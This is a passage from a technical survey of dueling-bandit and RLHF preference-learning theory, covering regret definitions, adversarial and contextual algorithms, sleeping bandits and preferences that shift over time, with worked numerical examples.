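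With one comparison per round, the guaranteed average regret is $(d^2/T)^{1/4}$ for spherical exploration, $(d^2/T)^{1/3}$ for ellipsoidal exploration of a smooth utility, and $(d^2/T)^{1/2}$ for the methods with $\sqrt T$ regret. All three equal 1 at $T=d^2$, so a larger exponent makes the guarantee shrink faster after that point but does not make it informative sooner.

Because of constants, Lu and colleagues' bound for ellipsoidal exploration can stay above their bound for spherical exploration for a long time. For a ball of radius 1 with $d=10$, $G=1$ and the Bradley-Terry link, their full bounds on average regret after a million rounds are about 0.73 with spherical exploration and 0.84 with ellipsoidal exploration. The ellipsoidal bound becomes the lower of the two only after about ten million comparisons.

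## What is lost if no utility is assumed?

A utility makes comparisons within a round consistent, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A table of win probabilities need not be consistent in this way. Its entry $P_t(i,j)$ is the chance that option $i$ beats option $j$ in round $t$, and the only requirement is that $P_t(i,j)+P_t(j,i)=1$. In the most general adversarial model, the learner chooses from a list of $K$ options, and the adversary may replace the whole table after every round.

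### Three answers that form a cycle

Suppose a system can give a brief, a detailed or a witty answer. Of its users, 40% rank them brief, detailed, witty; 20% rank them detailed, witty, brief; and 40% rank them witty, brief, detailed. Each person always picks the answer they rank higher. If a random user judges each pair, the win probabilities are:

| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against witty | Borda score | Share in the von Neumann winner |
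|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Detailed | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Witty | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 60% |

Even if every user's preferences are consistent, the population as a whole can prefer brief to detailed, detailed to witty, and witty to brief. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives this possibility as a reason to doubt that a single best option exists.

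A Condorcet winner would beat each of the other two answers more than half the time, and this example has none. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) mentions a web-search dataset that also lacks one. A Borda winner always exists, apart from ties, and in this example it is the brief answer.

Dudík and colleagues propose a third definition, the von Neumann winner, which is a random choice among the options that wins at least half the time against every option. The mixture in the last column is one. For example, it beats brief with probability $0.2(0.5)+0.2(0.2)+0.6(0.6)=0.5$. Such a mixture exists for every table because a duel is a symmetric game between two players who each pick an option, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player in such a game a randomised strategy that does not lose on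 average.

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are on the list. If the list contained four identical copies of the brief answer, each copy would score 0.54 and the witty answer 0.56, so the brief answer would no longer win. The von Neumann winner would split the brief answer's 20% probability among the copies. This matters for language models, which can easily produce several near-identical answers.

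With a fixed Bradley-Terry utility, the option with the highest utility is the winner under all three definitions. If no utility is assumed, the designer has to choose a definition, and the choice affects how fast a learner can succeed.

### Why Borda scores are expensive to learn

Let $b_t(i)$ be the Borda score of option $i$ in round $t$, and let $i_t$ and $j_t$ be the options shown. Borda regret is

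$$R_T^{\text{Borda}}=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^T\left(b_t(i)-\frac{b_t(i_t)+b_t(j_t)}{2}\right).$$

If regret counted only the first option, this would be an ordinary bandit problem. The learner could pick the second option uniformly at random, and each result would be a noisy reading of the first option's score. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* points out that standard bandit algorithms would then achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. But people see the second answer too, so regret must also count its quality. In the example, a random second answer trails brief by 0.1 on average, which adds 0.05 to the regret of every round.

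In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha and colleagues therefore limit how often the learner explores. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, adapts a standard exponential-weights method for bandits called EXP3:

1. It draws both options independently from the same distribution $q_t$ over the list.
2. If the first option, $i$, beats the second, $j$, it credits $i$ with an estimated score of $1/(K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(j))$. Every other estimate is zero.
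3. It gives each option a weight of $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the option's estimates so far.
4. It normalises the weights, multiplies them by $1-\gamma$ and adds $\gamma/K$ to each, which gives $q_{t+1}$.

The pair $(i,j)$ comes up with probability $q_t(i)q_t(j)$, so dividing by this makes the estimate correct on average for every option, whatever the table. (The score that it estimates counts the option itself among its opponents, which does not change the ranking.) The disadvantage is that rare pairs produce huge estimates. Ignoring constants, regret is at most

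$$\gamma T+\frac{\log K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{\gamma},$$

where the first term is the cost of uniform exploration and the last comes from the noise. Balancing the three gives a bound of $6(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten options, this is 0.79 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.17 after a million.

Saha and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ regret by more than constants and logarithms. Their proof divides the options into a good half and a poor half. Options in the same half tie, and good options beat poor ones with probability $0.9$, except for one good option that beats them with probability $0.9+\varepsilon$ and is therefore the Borda winner.

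The good options all tie with each other, so the learner can identify the special one only by comparing good options with poor ones. Each such comparison adds about 0.2 to the regret. The learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them for each candidate, so finding the special option adds about $K/\varepsilon^2$ in total, while not finding it adds about $\varepsilon T$. The adversary makes these two amounts equal by setting $\varepsilon=(K/T)^{1/3}$, which is 0.1 for ten options and 10,000 rounds. Both are then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

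The table in this proof could not come from a fixed Bradley-Terry utility, because under that model two options that tie have equal utilities and must do equally well against any third option.

Changing utilities can restore it. Suppose the poor options always have utility 0 and the special option always has utility 2. In each round, one coin toss sets the utility of all the other good options to 3 or 1. On average the special option ties with the other good options, but it beats poor options 88.1% of the time, while the others beat them only 84.2% of the time. The learner gets the same kind of data as in the proof, and a smaller swing in utility gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. Saha and colleagues left open whether regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is possible when an adversary chooses the utilities. This construction indicates that it is not possible for Borda regret.

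### How to get back to a square root

Gajane and colleagues achieve the faster rate by assuming utilities and more informative feedback. In their model, the adversary gives each option a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 in every round, and regret is lost utility. Their algorithm, REX3, also draws both options, $a$ and $b$, from one distribution $p$ with exponential weights. It then observes $u_a-u_b$ and updates only these two options, using the estimates

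$$\hat c_a=\frac{u_a-u_b}{2p_a},\qquad \hat c_b=\frac{u_b-u_a}{2p_b}.$$

On average, the estimate for any option equals its utility minus the average utility of the learner's own picks. Subtracting the same number from every option's utility leaves the ranking unchanged, so the learner can compare options against its own picks and does not need poor opponents. Regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

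Saha and colleagues object that observing the size of the difference is much closer to ordinary bandit feedback than to a comparison. The objection has less force if utilities can only be 0 or 1, because the feedback is then a win, a loss or a draw. But *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) observes that this restriction divides the options into two groups, good and bad. If people settle draws by tossing a coin, a single bit recording the winner has the right mean. More generally, the method needs the win probability to be linear in the utility difference, $(1+u_a-u_b)/2$.

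The Bradley-Terry curve is not linear, and a learner with a fixed list of options cannot rely on close comparisons. Changing utilities can then produce the same data as a fixed utility that favours the opposite option, as in the earlier example with only the options $+1$ and $-1$. Utility regret can therefore be proportional to $T$.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, avoid utilities altogether by changing what regret counts. They ask how often one fixed option $k$ would have beaten the options that the learner showed:

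$$R_T^{\text{defeat}}=\max_k\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{P_t(k,i_t)+P_t(k,j_t)-1}{2}.$$

Their algorithm runs two copies of EXP3 against each other. One picks the first option, $i_t$, the other picks the second, $j_t$, and each receives a reward of 1 if its option wins. Compared with always playing $k$, the first copy falls short by $P_t(k,j_t)-P_t(i_t,j_t)$ and the second by $P_t(k,i_t)-P_t(j_t,i_t)$. Since $P_t(i_t,j_t)+P_t(j_t,i_t)=1$, these shortfalls add up to exactly twice the regret in that round. Each copy receives its own reward as feedback and can treat the other as part of the adversary, so ordinary bandit guarantees apply to both. Regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of tables.

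Under this definition, a learner has no reason to explore poor options. On the table from the lower-bound proof, nothing beats the good options more than half the time, so a learner that shows only those has no regret and never has to find the special one.

Minimising the two kinds of regret can require opposite behaviour. In the cycle, a learner that always shows the brief answer has no Borda regret, but the witty answer would beat it 60% of the time, so its defeat regret grows by 0.1 per round. A learner that draws both answers from the von Neumann mixture has no defeat regret on average, but its Borda regret grows by 0.1 per round. Defeat regret seems the better target for a system that should show good answers, since beating answers nobody would want to see is a poor reason to prefer an answer. It is also a more lenient measure, because the learner's own picks determine how strong the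 opposition is.

Gajane and colleagues place these problems in a wider theory called partial monitoring, which covers games where the feedback need not reveal the learner's loss. Finite games of this kind have only four possible growth rates for regret: none, $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$. The last three all occur here. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

| What regret counts | How people choose | Growth | Ten options, 10,000 rounds |
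|---|---|---|---|
| Lost utility | Win probability linear in the utility difference | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 316 |
| Lost utility | Bradley-Terry, fixed list, changing utilities | $T$ | 10,000 |
| Lost Borda score | Any table | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 |
| Defeats by one fixed option | Any table | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 316 |

### One algorithm for stable and changing tables

The method of pitting two copies against each other works with other bandit algorithms too. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, use one that adapts to easy problems. Their algorithm has defeat regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ for any sequence of tables. If the table is fixed and has a Condorcet winner that beats option $k$ with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta_k$, regret is also at most about

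$$\sum_{k}\frac{4\log T+12}{\Delta_k},$$

where the sum leaves out the winner. The learner does not need to know which case it is in. With ten options and gaps of 0.1, however, the second bound becomes the smaller one only after about 190,000 rounds.

Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, extend this to systems that show $m$ options and learn only which one the person picked. Their reduction fills the $m$ places with copies of two options and passes the result to Saha and Gaillard's algorithm. Regret at most doubles, to $8\sqrt{KT}+2$, but showing more options does not speed up learning. They also assume that the same option wins at least half of its comparisons with every other option in every round. The adversary can then change only the margins, which makes it much weaker than one that can choose any sequence of tables. Saha and Gaillard's $\sqrt{KT}$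 bound does not need this assumption.

For Borda regret, Akash and colleagues propose a second algorithm, SA-MiDEX. It first assumes that the table is fixed, compares every pair many times and gradually eliminates weak options. If later results differ too much from the early ones, it switches permanently to exponential weights. For a fixed table, the stated regret bound is of order $K\log(KT)/\Delta^2$ per weak option, plus the regret from the early comparisons. Against an adversary, it is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}+K\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of early comparisons is a serious drawback. With ten options, the formula requires about 22,000 in a run of a million rounds and more than 15,000 in a run of 10,000, so the shorter run would end before the learner could use the results.

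A short calculation also casts doubt on the adversarial bound. Suppose there are ten options and 100 million rounds, and one option wins every comparison at first. The algorithm settles on it within about two million rounds and then compares it only with itself, apart from occasional random checks. If this option starts to lose every comparison after ten million rounds, the remaining 90 million rounds contain only about 400 random checks, or about four for each ordered pair. The alarm requires at least several hundred comparisons of a single pair, so it would almost certainly not go off, and regret would grow in proportion to $T$. The proof sketch limits how far results can drift in the comparisons that the algorithm makes, but here almost none of those comparisons would reveal the change.

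### When the pair shown affects the next situation

In all these models, a poor pair adds to regret only in its own round. A recommendation page is different, because the items on it can affect where the user goes next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study this in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, using a Markov decision process, a standard model of multi-step tasks. Each of $T$ episodes has $H$ steps. At each step, the learner is in one of $S$ states, shows a pair of options and sees which one wins. The pair also influences the next state. The adversary fixes a separate preference table for every state and episode in advance, so the learner's choices affect which states it visits but not the preferences there.

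Measured in Borda scores, the best achievable regret is of order

$$(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

up to logarithms, if the learner knows how pairs affect states. Tsuchiya and colleagues proved both the upper and the lower bound, and used language models to help sharpen them for an October 2026 revision. If pairs had no effect on the next state, the factor $H^3$ would fall to $H^2$. For episodes of eight steps, such effects therefore double the regret.

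In the lower-bound construction, the learner must again compare good options with poor ones, but now every informative pair also sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. Each such comparison therefore adds regret on the order of $H$ instead of a constant.

Their algorithm chooses how often to visit each state and show each pair there, and reserves a fixed share of the visits to each state for uniformly random pairs. Because this exploration is part of the plan, the learner can account for its effect on later states. Drawing the two options independently, as Dueling-EXP3 does, would not work, because a policy meant to show only the pairs (1,1) and (2,2) would also show (1,2), which might lead to a different state.

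With 100 states and ten options, the formula gives an average regret per step of 0.46 after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner also has to learn how pairs affect states, the bound has an extra term of order $HS^4K^2$. This term depends on $T$ only through logarithms, but in this example it exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first ten billion episodes.

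In the model, someone judges a pair at every step, but people who train language models often compare whole answers or conversations. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave adversarial feedback of that kind for future work.

### What linearity and utility each contribute

Linearity and utility are separate assumptions. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, features describe pairs instead of single options, and the win probability depends on $\langle\theta_t,\phi_{ij}\rangle$, where $\phi_{ij}=-\phi_{ji}$. This model allows preferences to be cyclic. For example, a single feature that equals 1 for brief against detailed, detailed against witty, and witty against brief creates a cycle whenever its weight is positive.

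The same paper gives an algorithm for linear win probabilities that an adversary may change, with Borda regret of order $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With ten features, a million options and a million rounds, this is about 52,000, ignoring constants. The bound for an arbitrary table is 2.4 million, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Linearity thus replaces $K$ with $d$ in the bound, apart from the logarithm, but the bound still grows as $T^{2/3}$ rather than $\sqrt T$. Some such structure is essential when the options are all the answers a language model could give.

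A rough sketch suggests that a fast rate for defeat regret does not require the Bradley-Terry utility itself. Suppose that $P_t(i,j)=\tfrac12+\langle x_i,M_tx_j\rangle$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the options' $d$-dimensional feature vectors and $M_t$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. Preferences can still form cycles, but an option's win probability against any given opponent is linear in its own features. Each of the two competing copies could therefore run an algorithm for adversarial linear bandits, and total regret should be of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

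A utility provides a clear target. If it is fixed, the competing definitions agree on one best option. The option with the highest total utility is still well defined if the utility changes, and a learner that can make close comparisons can approach it. Without a utility, the table does not record how much better one option is than another.

A learner that wrongly assumes a utility will still produce a ranking. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the cycle ranks the three options by their Borda scores, with utilities of about 0.27 for brief, 0 for witty and $-0.27$ for detailed. It predicts that brief beats witty 57% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. It makes the same error about witty against detailed, so it gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairings.

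About 100 comparisons of each pair would be enough to reveal a cycle of this size, but they would not show whether utilities exist. Each user in this example could still have a utility, and any of the three answers could have the highest average utility, depending on how strong each group's preferences are.

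## What if only the prompts or the available answers change?

The best answer can change from round to round even if people's preferences don't. A careful paragraph may suit a question about the sky but not a request for the capital of France, and some answers may be unavailable in some rounds. Contextual dueling bandits model changing prompts, and sleeping bandits model changing sets of available answers. In the standard versions that use pairwise comparisons, preferences are fixed, so old comparisons stay valid and the learner can compete with the best available answer in each round rather than with a single answer for all rounds.

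### New prompts, same weights

In a contextual dueling bandit, each round begins with a prompt, which determines the set $\mathcal D_t$ of feature vectors the learner can choose from. The preference parameter $\theta$ is the same in every round. The person in the earlier example has weights $(3,1)$ for accuracy and brevity. For "Why is the sky blue?", the careful paragraph A has utility 2.9 and the breezy line B has 2.3. For "What is the capital of France?", suppose a long answer has features $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and a one-word answer has $(0.9,\,1)$. Their utilities are 2.8 and 3.7, so the short answer is better for this prompt, even though the weights are the same.

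Regret compares the learner with the best answer to each prompt:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{x\in\mathcal D_t}\langle\theta,x\rangle-\frac{\langle\theta,x_t\rangle+\langle\theta,x'_t\rangle}{2}\right).$$

This benchmark changes with every prompt, but the fixed rule of picking the answer with the highest $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ attains it. Once the learner has estimated $\theta$ accurately, it has almost no regret on any prompt, even new ones.

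### Why regret grows like $d\sqrt T$

The standard method fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ is. Let $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$, where $z_s$ is the feature difference in round $s$, and let $\lVert v\rVert_V$ stand for $\sqrt{\langle v,Vv\rangle}$. With high probability, the true parameter lies in the confidence ellipsoid

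$$\big\{\theta:\ \lVert\theta-\hat\theta_t\rVert_{V_t}\le b_t\big\},$$

where $b_t$ is of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the link function. The estimated utility difference between two answers $x$ and $x'$ is then off by at most $b_t\lVert x-x'\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$. Suppose the learner has seen 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in accuracy alone and four between answers that differ by 1 in brevity alone. With $\lambda=1$, the possible error is $0.10\,b_t$ for a difference of 1 in accuracy and $0.45\,b_t$ for a difference of 1 in brevity.

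Li and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose the pair. The first answer, $x_t$, has the highest estimated utility. The second maximises

$$\langle\hat\theta_t,x\rangle+b_t\lVert x-x_t\rVert_{V_t^{-1}},$$

so it is an answer that looks good and differs from $x_t$ in ways the learner knows little about. (They measure uncertainty with a matrix that also includes the slope of the link, which improves the dependence on $\kappa$.) Giving an option the benefit of the doubt in this way is known as optimism.

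The regret bound follows in a few lines. If $x^*$ is the best answer to the prompt, its optimistic score is at most that of $x'_t$, and therefore

$$\langle\theta,x^*-x_t\rangle\ \le\ \langle\hat\theta_t,x'_t-x_t\rangle+b_t\lVert z_t\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}\ \le\ b_t\lVert z_t\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The last step holds because no answer has a higher estimated utility than $x_t$. A similar calculation limits the shortfall of $x'_t$ to twice this amount, so the regret in round $t$ is at most $1.5\,b_t\lVert z_t\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$. The learner can lose a lot only by showing a pair it is uncertain about, and the comparison then reduces that uncertainty. Each round multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+\lVert z_t\rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, and the determinant cannot grow very fast. If features have length at most 1 and $\lambda=4$, this gives

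$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t\rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}}\le2d\log(1+T/d).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the norms themselves sum to at most $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}$. Multiplying by $b_t$, which contributes another factor of $\sqrt d$, gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

This argument holds for any order of prompts, so an adversary could choose them. But it requires $\theta$ to stay fixed, because it uses every past comparison as evidence about the current parameter.

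The factor that depends on $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the range of utilities. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose required number of comparisons grows only polynomially with that range. The improvement matters most for questions with an objectively correct answer, where almost everyone makes the same choice.

A system that collects labels before release does not need to show good answers while it learns. In this setting, Li and colleagues choose the prompt and pair of answers with the largest $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ in the norm that measures uncertainty, regardless of how good the answers are. After $T$ comparisons, the final policy falls short of the best one by order $d/\sqrt{\kappa T}$ per prompt.

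### Learning without storing the data

Maximum likelihood has to go back over all the old comparisons whenever a new one arrives, so round $t$ takes time of order $t\log t$. Li and colleagues replace it with a form of mirror descent that uses each comparison once and then discards it. The update is

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+\eta\,\tilde H_t^{-1}\big(y_t-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta_t,z_t\rangle)\big)z_t,$$

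followed by a move to the nearest allowed parameter if necessary. The matrix $\tilde H_t$ adds up the curvature $\sigma'(\langle\hat\theta,z\rangle)\,zz^\top$ of past comparisons, plus a term for the current one. For $d=4{,}096$ the matrix has about 17 million entries, whether the learner has seen ten comparisons or ten million. Li and colleagues proved that the estimate stays about as close to $\theta$ as the best maximum-likelihood analyses guarantee, and that regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$.

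The adversarial algorithms also use mirror descent, but they use it to update the option the learner shows, with steps that stay large enough to follow a change. Here it updates the estimate of $\theta$. Because $\tilde H_t$ keeps growing, steps in a given direction shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons that have covered that direction. Shrinking steps are suited to averaging out noise when $\theta$ is fixed, but they make the learner slow to adapt when $\theta$ changes.

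For language models, even one matrix of this size is inconvenient, so the experiments approximate its effect using products of the curvature with single vectors. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured how often the models predicted held-out choices:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: seconds | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: seconds |
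|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5% | 4,876 | 67.4% | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, selected pairs | 69.8% | 4,982 | 67.3% | 4,701 |
| One pass, random pairs | 69.0% | 1,456 | 66.8% | 1,312 |
| One pass, selected pairs | 70.4% | 1,489 | 67.1% | 1,325 |

One-pass training was more than three times as fast, with about the same accuracy. Selecting informative pairs improved the one-pass method by 1.5 points on Llama but by only 0.3 on Qwen, where the reported uncertainty is about half a point.

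To imitate deployment, Li and colleagues also split the dataset into 20 chunks and processed them in order. In these runs, their rule for choosing pairs ranked sampled answers by estimated reward and paired the top answer with another from near the top, instead of computing the ellipsoid. It earned more reward than showing random answers, the best two, or the best and the worst. Because all the chunks come from one dataset, the test shows that the method can handle new prompts but gives little evidence about how it handles changed preferences.

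### Win probabilities that depend on the prompt

A contextual model need not assume a linear utility, or any utility. Dudík and colleagues let each prompt have its own table of win probabilities and looked for a von Neumann winner among policies. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022) uses a harder benchmark, best-response regret, which compares the learner with the strongest opponent for each prompt. The learner must randomise to do well, because if preferences form a cycle, any fixed answer would lose to another. The paper's algorithm achieves the optimal rate for a finite list of answers if the class of functions the learner searches contains the true one, an assumption called realizability.

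It also needs an online regression oracle, a subroutine that predicts well on any sequence of examples presented one at a time. Such subroutines are often impractical for complex models. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, instead use offline oracles, which fit a predictor to a batch of data as ordinary training does. The paper also covers a continuous range of actions, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

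This rate may not measure the same thing as the lower bound of $d\sqrt T$ for linear utilities on a cube, although it looks better. In an earlier abstract, Saha and Schapire note that their bound for finite lists explicitly includes the oracle's performance. The error of a regression with $d$ unknown weights grows with $d$, which could account for the missing factor of $\sqrt d$.

Offline oracles usually require a stronger assumption about the data. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) explains that an offline oracle takes independent samples from one population, and that earlier guarantees for contextual bandits with such oracles assume prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If preferences changed halfway through a batch, the oracle would fit the average of two populations.

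### When the penalty does the exploring

Optimism requires a lot of computation for large models, and practical RLHF systems usually just use their current estimates. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that using current estimates can be enough when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the policy that would be optimal if the fitted reward were correct. Its regret grows only like $\log T$.

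The penalty explains why exploration is unnecessary and why the rate is so fast. If rewards $r$ lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Its probability for any answer is therefore within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's. With $\beta=1$, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time has a probability of at least 3.7% under every candidate policy, so the learner never stops collecting evidence about it.

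Small errors in the reward also lower the objective very little. In the earlier example where the reference model finds A and B equally likely and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.646. A learner that overestimates the utility gap by 0.2 gives A with probability 0.690 and loses 0.0044 on the penalised objective. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.0011, a quarter as much. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, which shrinks like $1/t$ as comparisons accumulate, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$.

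This result is consistent with the $\sqrt T$ lower bounds because it measures a different loss. Wu and colleagues count only the answer from the learned policy, although people also see one from the unimproved reference model in every round. If the reference model's answers are worse by 0.3 on average, averaging the loss over both answers would add about 0.15 in every round, indefinitely. The bound also includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, ignoring all other constants, $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ exceeds $\sqrt T$ for the first few hundred billion rounds.

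The proof assumes independent prompts and a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. In simulations with six actions and $\beta=1$, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, by Lee, Hong and colleagues, studies greedy policies under other kinds of penalties, in a model where preferences can form cycles.

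### When some answers are unavailable

A shop runs out of stock, a website goes down, or a safety filter blocks an answer that the system could have shown yesterday. In a sleeping bandit, the learner has a list of $K$ options but can choose only from an available set $S_t$ in round $t$. The best option overall may be missing, so the benchmark needs a new definition. Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022), in *One Arrow, Two Kills*, compare several:

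- External regret compares the learner with each option separately, counting only the rounds in which that option was available.
- Ordering regret compares it with the best fixed ranking of all the options, which always picks the highest-ranked one available.
- Policy regret compares it with the best rule that assigns a choice to every possible available set.

External regret can be zero even when a learner makes an obvious mistake. Suppose that a good, a middling and a poor answer always have utilities 3, 2 and 1. The poor answer is unavailable for the first 5,000 rounds and the good one for the next 5,000. A learner that shows the good answer in the first half and the poor one in the second has no external regret, because it earns 5,000 more than the middling answer would in the first half and 5,000 less in the second. Its ordering regret is 5,000, because ranking the answers by utility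 would have led it to choose the middling answer in the second half.

Ordering regret is the better target, but a good strategy can be hard to compute. If an adversary controls both the utilities and the available sets, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm. With unlimited computation, a learner could achieve regret of order $K\sqrt{T\log K}$ by assigning a weight to every ranking and gradually shifting weight to the better ones. But this quickly becomes impractical, since ten options have 3.6 million rankings and twenty have more than $10^{18}$.

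Arbitrary policies add a statistical difficulty. If an adversary can make utilities depend on the available set, experience with one set may not help with another, and ten options have 1,023 non-empty sets. Efficient algorithms with low ordering regret exist when the utilities come from a fixed distribution. They also exist when the available sets come from a fixed distribution and an adversary picks the utilities independently of the sets.

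Gaillard and colleagues propose a measure called internal regret. For each pair of options $i$ and $j$, it is how much the learner would have gained by showing $j$ whenever it showed $i$ and $j$ was available. In the example, the internal regret for replacing the poor answer with the middling one is 5,000, so the measure reflects the mistake. Their algorithm, SI-EXP3, keeps internal regret below $2\sqrt{2TK\log K}$ for every pair, for any sequence of utilities between 0 and 1 and any available sets. This bound also implies low ordering regret if the utilities come from a fixed distribution.

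### Comparisons among the options on offer

*Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Sleeping* (Saha and Gaillard, 2021) extends this setting to comparisons. An adversary picks $S_t$, the learner shows two options from it, and the benchmark is the best available option. The win probabilities are fixed, and the options can be ranked so that each beats every lower one at least half the time. The earlier cycle of brief, detailed and witty answers would violate this assumption, because no ranking predicts the winner of all three pairings.

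They proved that any learner that does well on every problem must, in the worst case, have regret of at least order

$$\sum_{i<j}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_{ij}},$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which the win probability of $i$ over $j$ exceeds one half. For a common gap $\Delta$ this is of order $K^2\log T/\Delta$, compared with $K\log T/\Delta$ when every option is always available. The adversary achieves this by offering two options at a time and working through all the pairs. Knowing that option 1 beats options 2 and 3 doesn't tell the learner which of those two is better, so it has to learn each pair separately. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 6,200 instead of 1,400, ignoring constants.

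A Bradley-Terry utility would weaken this argument, because the difference between options 2 and 3 follows from how each compares with option 1. With a linear utility and fixed $\theta$, a sleeping problem is a contextual problem in which $\mathcal D_t$ contains the available options. The confidence-ellipsoid method then gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$, regardless of how many options there are or who decides which are available.

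One of Saha and Gaillard's algorithms keeps an optimistic estimate of every win probability. It draws the first option from those that could plausibly beat the largest number of available options, and pairs it with its strongest plausible challenger. With probability $1-\delta$, its regret is at most of order $K^3\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$, which does not grow with $T$. This bound is weak when options are nearly tied, and Gaillard and colleagues note that the worst case over all gaps is of order $T^{2/3}$.

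Running two copies of SI-EXP3 against each other reduces this to $\sqrt T$. The adversary can also declare individual pairs unavailable, which lets a designer forbid pairing an answer with itself. The regret bound is $2K^2\sqrt{2TK\log K}$. For ten options, this is smaller than the largest possible regret only after about seven million rounds.

### The same question in March and in June

Suppose that people see answers A and B to "Why is the sky blue?" in March and again in June. In March their weights are $(3,1)$, and they pick A 64.6% of the time. By June their weights are $(1,3)$, perhaps because more of them read on their phones, and they pick A only 19.8% of the time. The prompt and the available answers are the same in both months.

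A contextual model with fixed $\theta$ cannot describe a change in preference between the same two answers, because identical features give identical win probabilities. A sleeping model with a fixed table cannot either, since A and B are available in both months. Both models can handle a June in which people ask different questions or in which A is no longer on offer.

A learner that assumes fixed preferences will treat the reversal as noise. After 10,000 comparisons of A with B in March, A's overall win rate stays above one half until about 4,800 more arrive in June. During that period, showing A twice adds 1.4 to the regret each round. The delay could be much longer in practice, because a learner that has settled on A mostly compares A with itself, and the outcomes of those comparisons are random. The penalised policy of Wu and colleagues would keep showing B and collecting relevant data,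 but its maximum-likelihood fit would still average the results from the two months.

With equal numbers of comparisons from both months, A wins 42% of the time, and the fitted utility difference is about $-0.32$. The true difference is $+0.6$ in one month and $-1.4$ in the other. More data would narrow the confidence interval around $-0.32$, which is wrong for both months.

### Could the date be part of the prompt?

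One reply is that tastes only seem to change because the features leave something out. If the system knows the date or who is choosing, it can add this information to the features and keep $\theta$ fixed. The month, for example, has to interact with the other features, so that accuracy in March and accuracy in June have separate weights. Adding the month on its own would have no effect, because both answers share it and it cancels in $z_t$.

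This multiplies the number of weights. With $m$ groups of equal size and a separate learner for each, every learner has $T/m$ rounds and regret of order $d\sqrt{T/m}$. The total is of order $d\sqrt{mT}$. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Separate weights for | Number of groups | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one $\theta$ for all rounds) | 1 | 0.01 |
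| Each calendar month | 12 | 0.035 |
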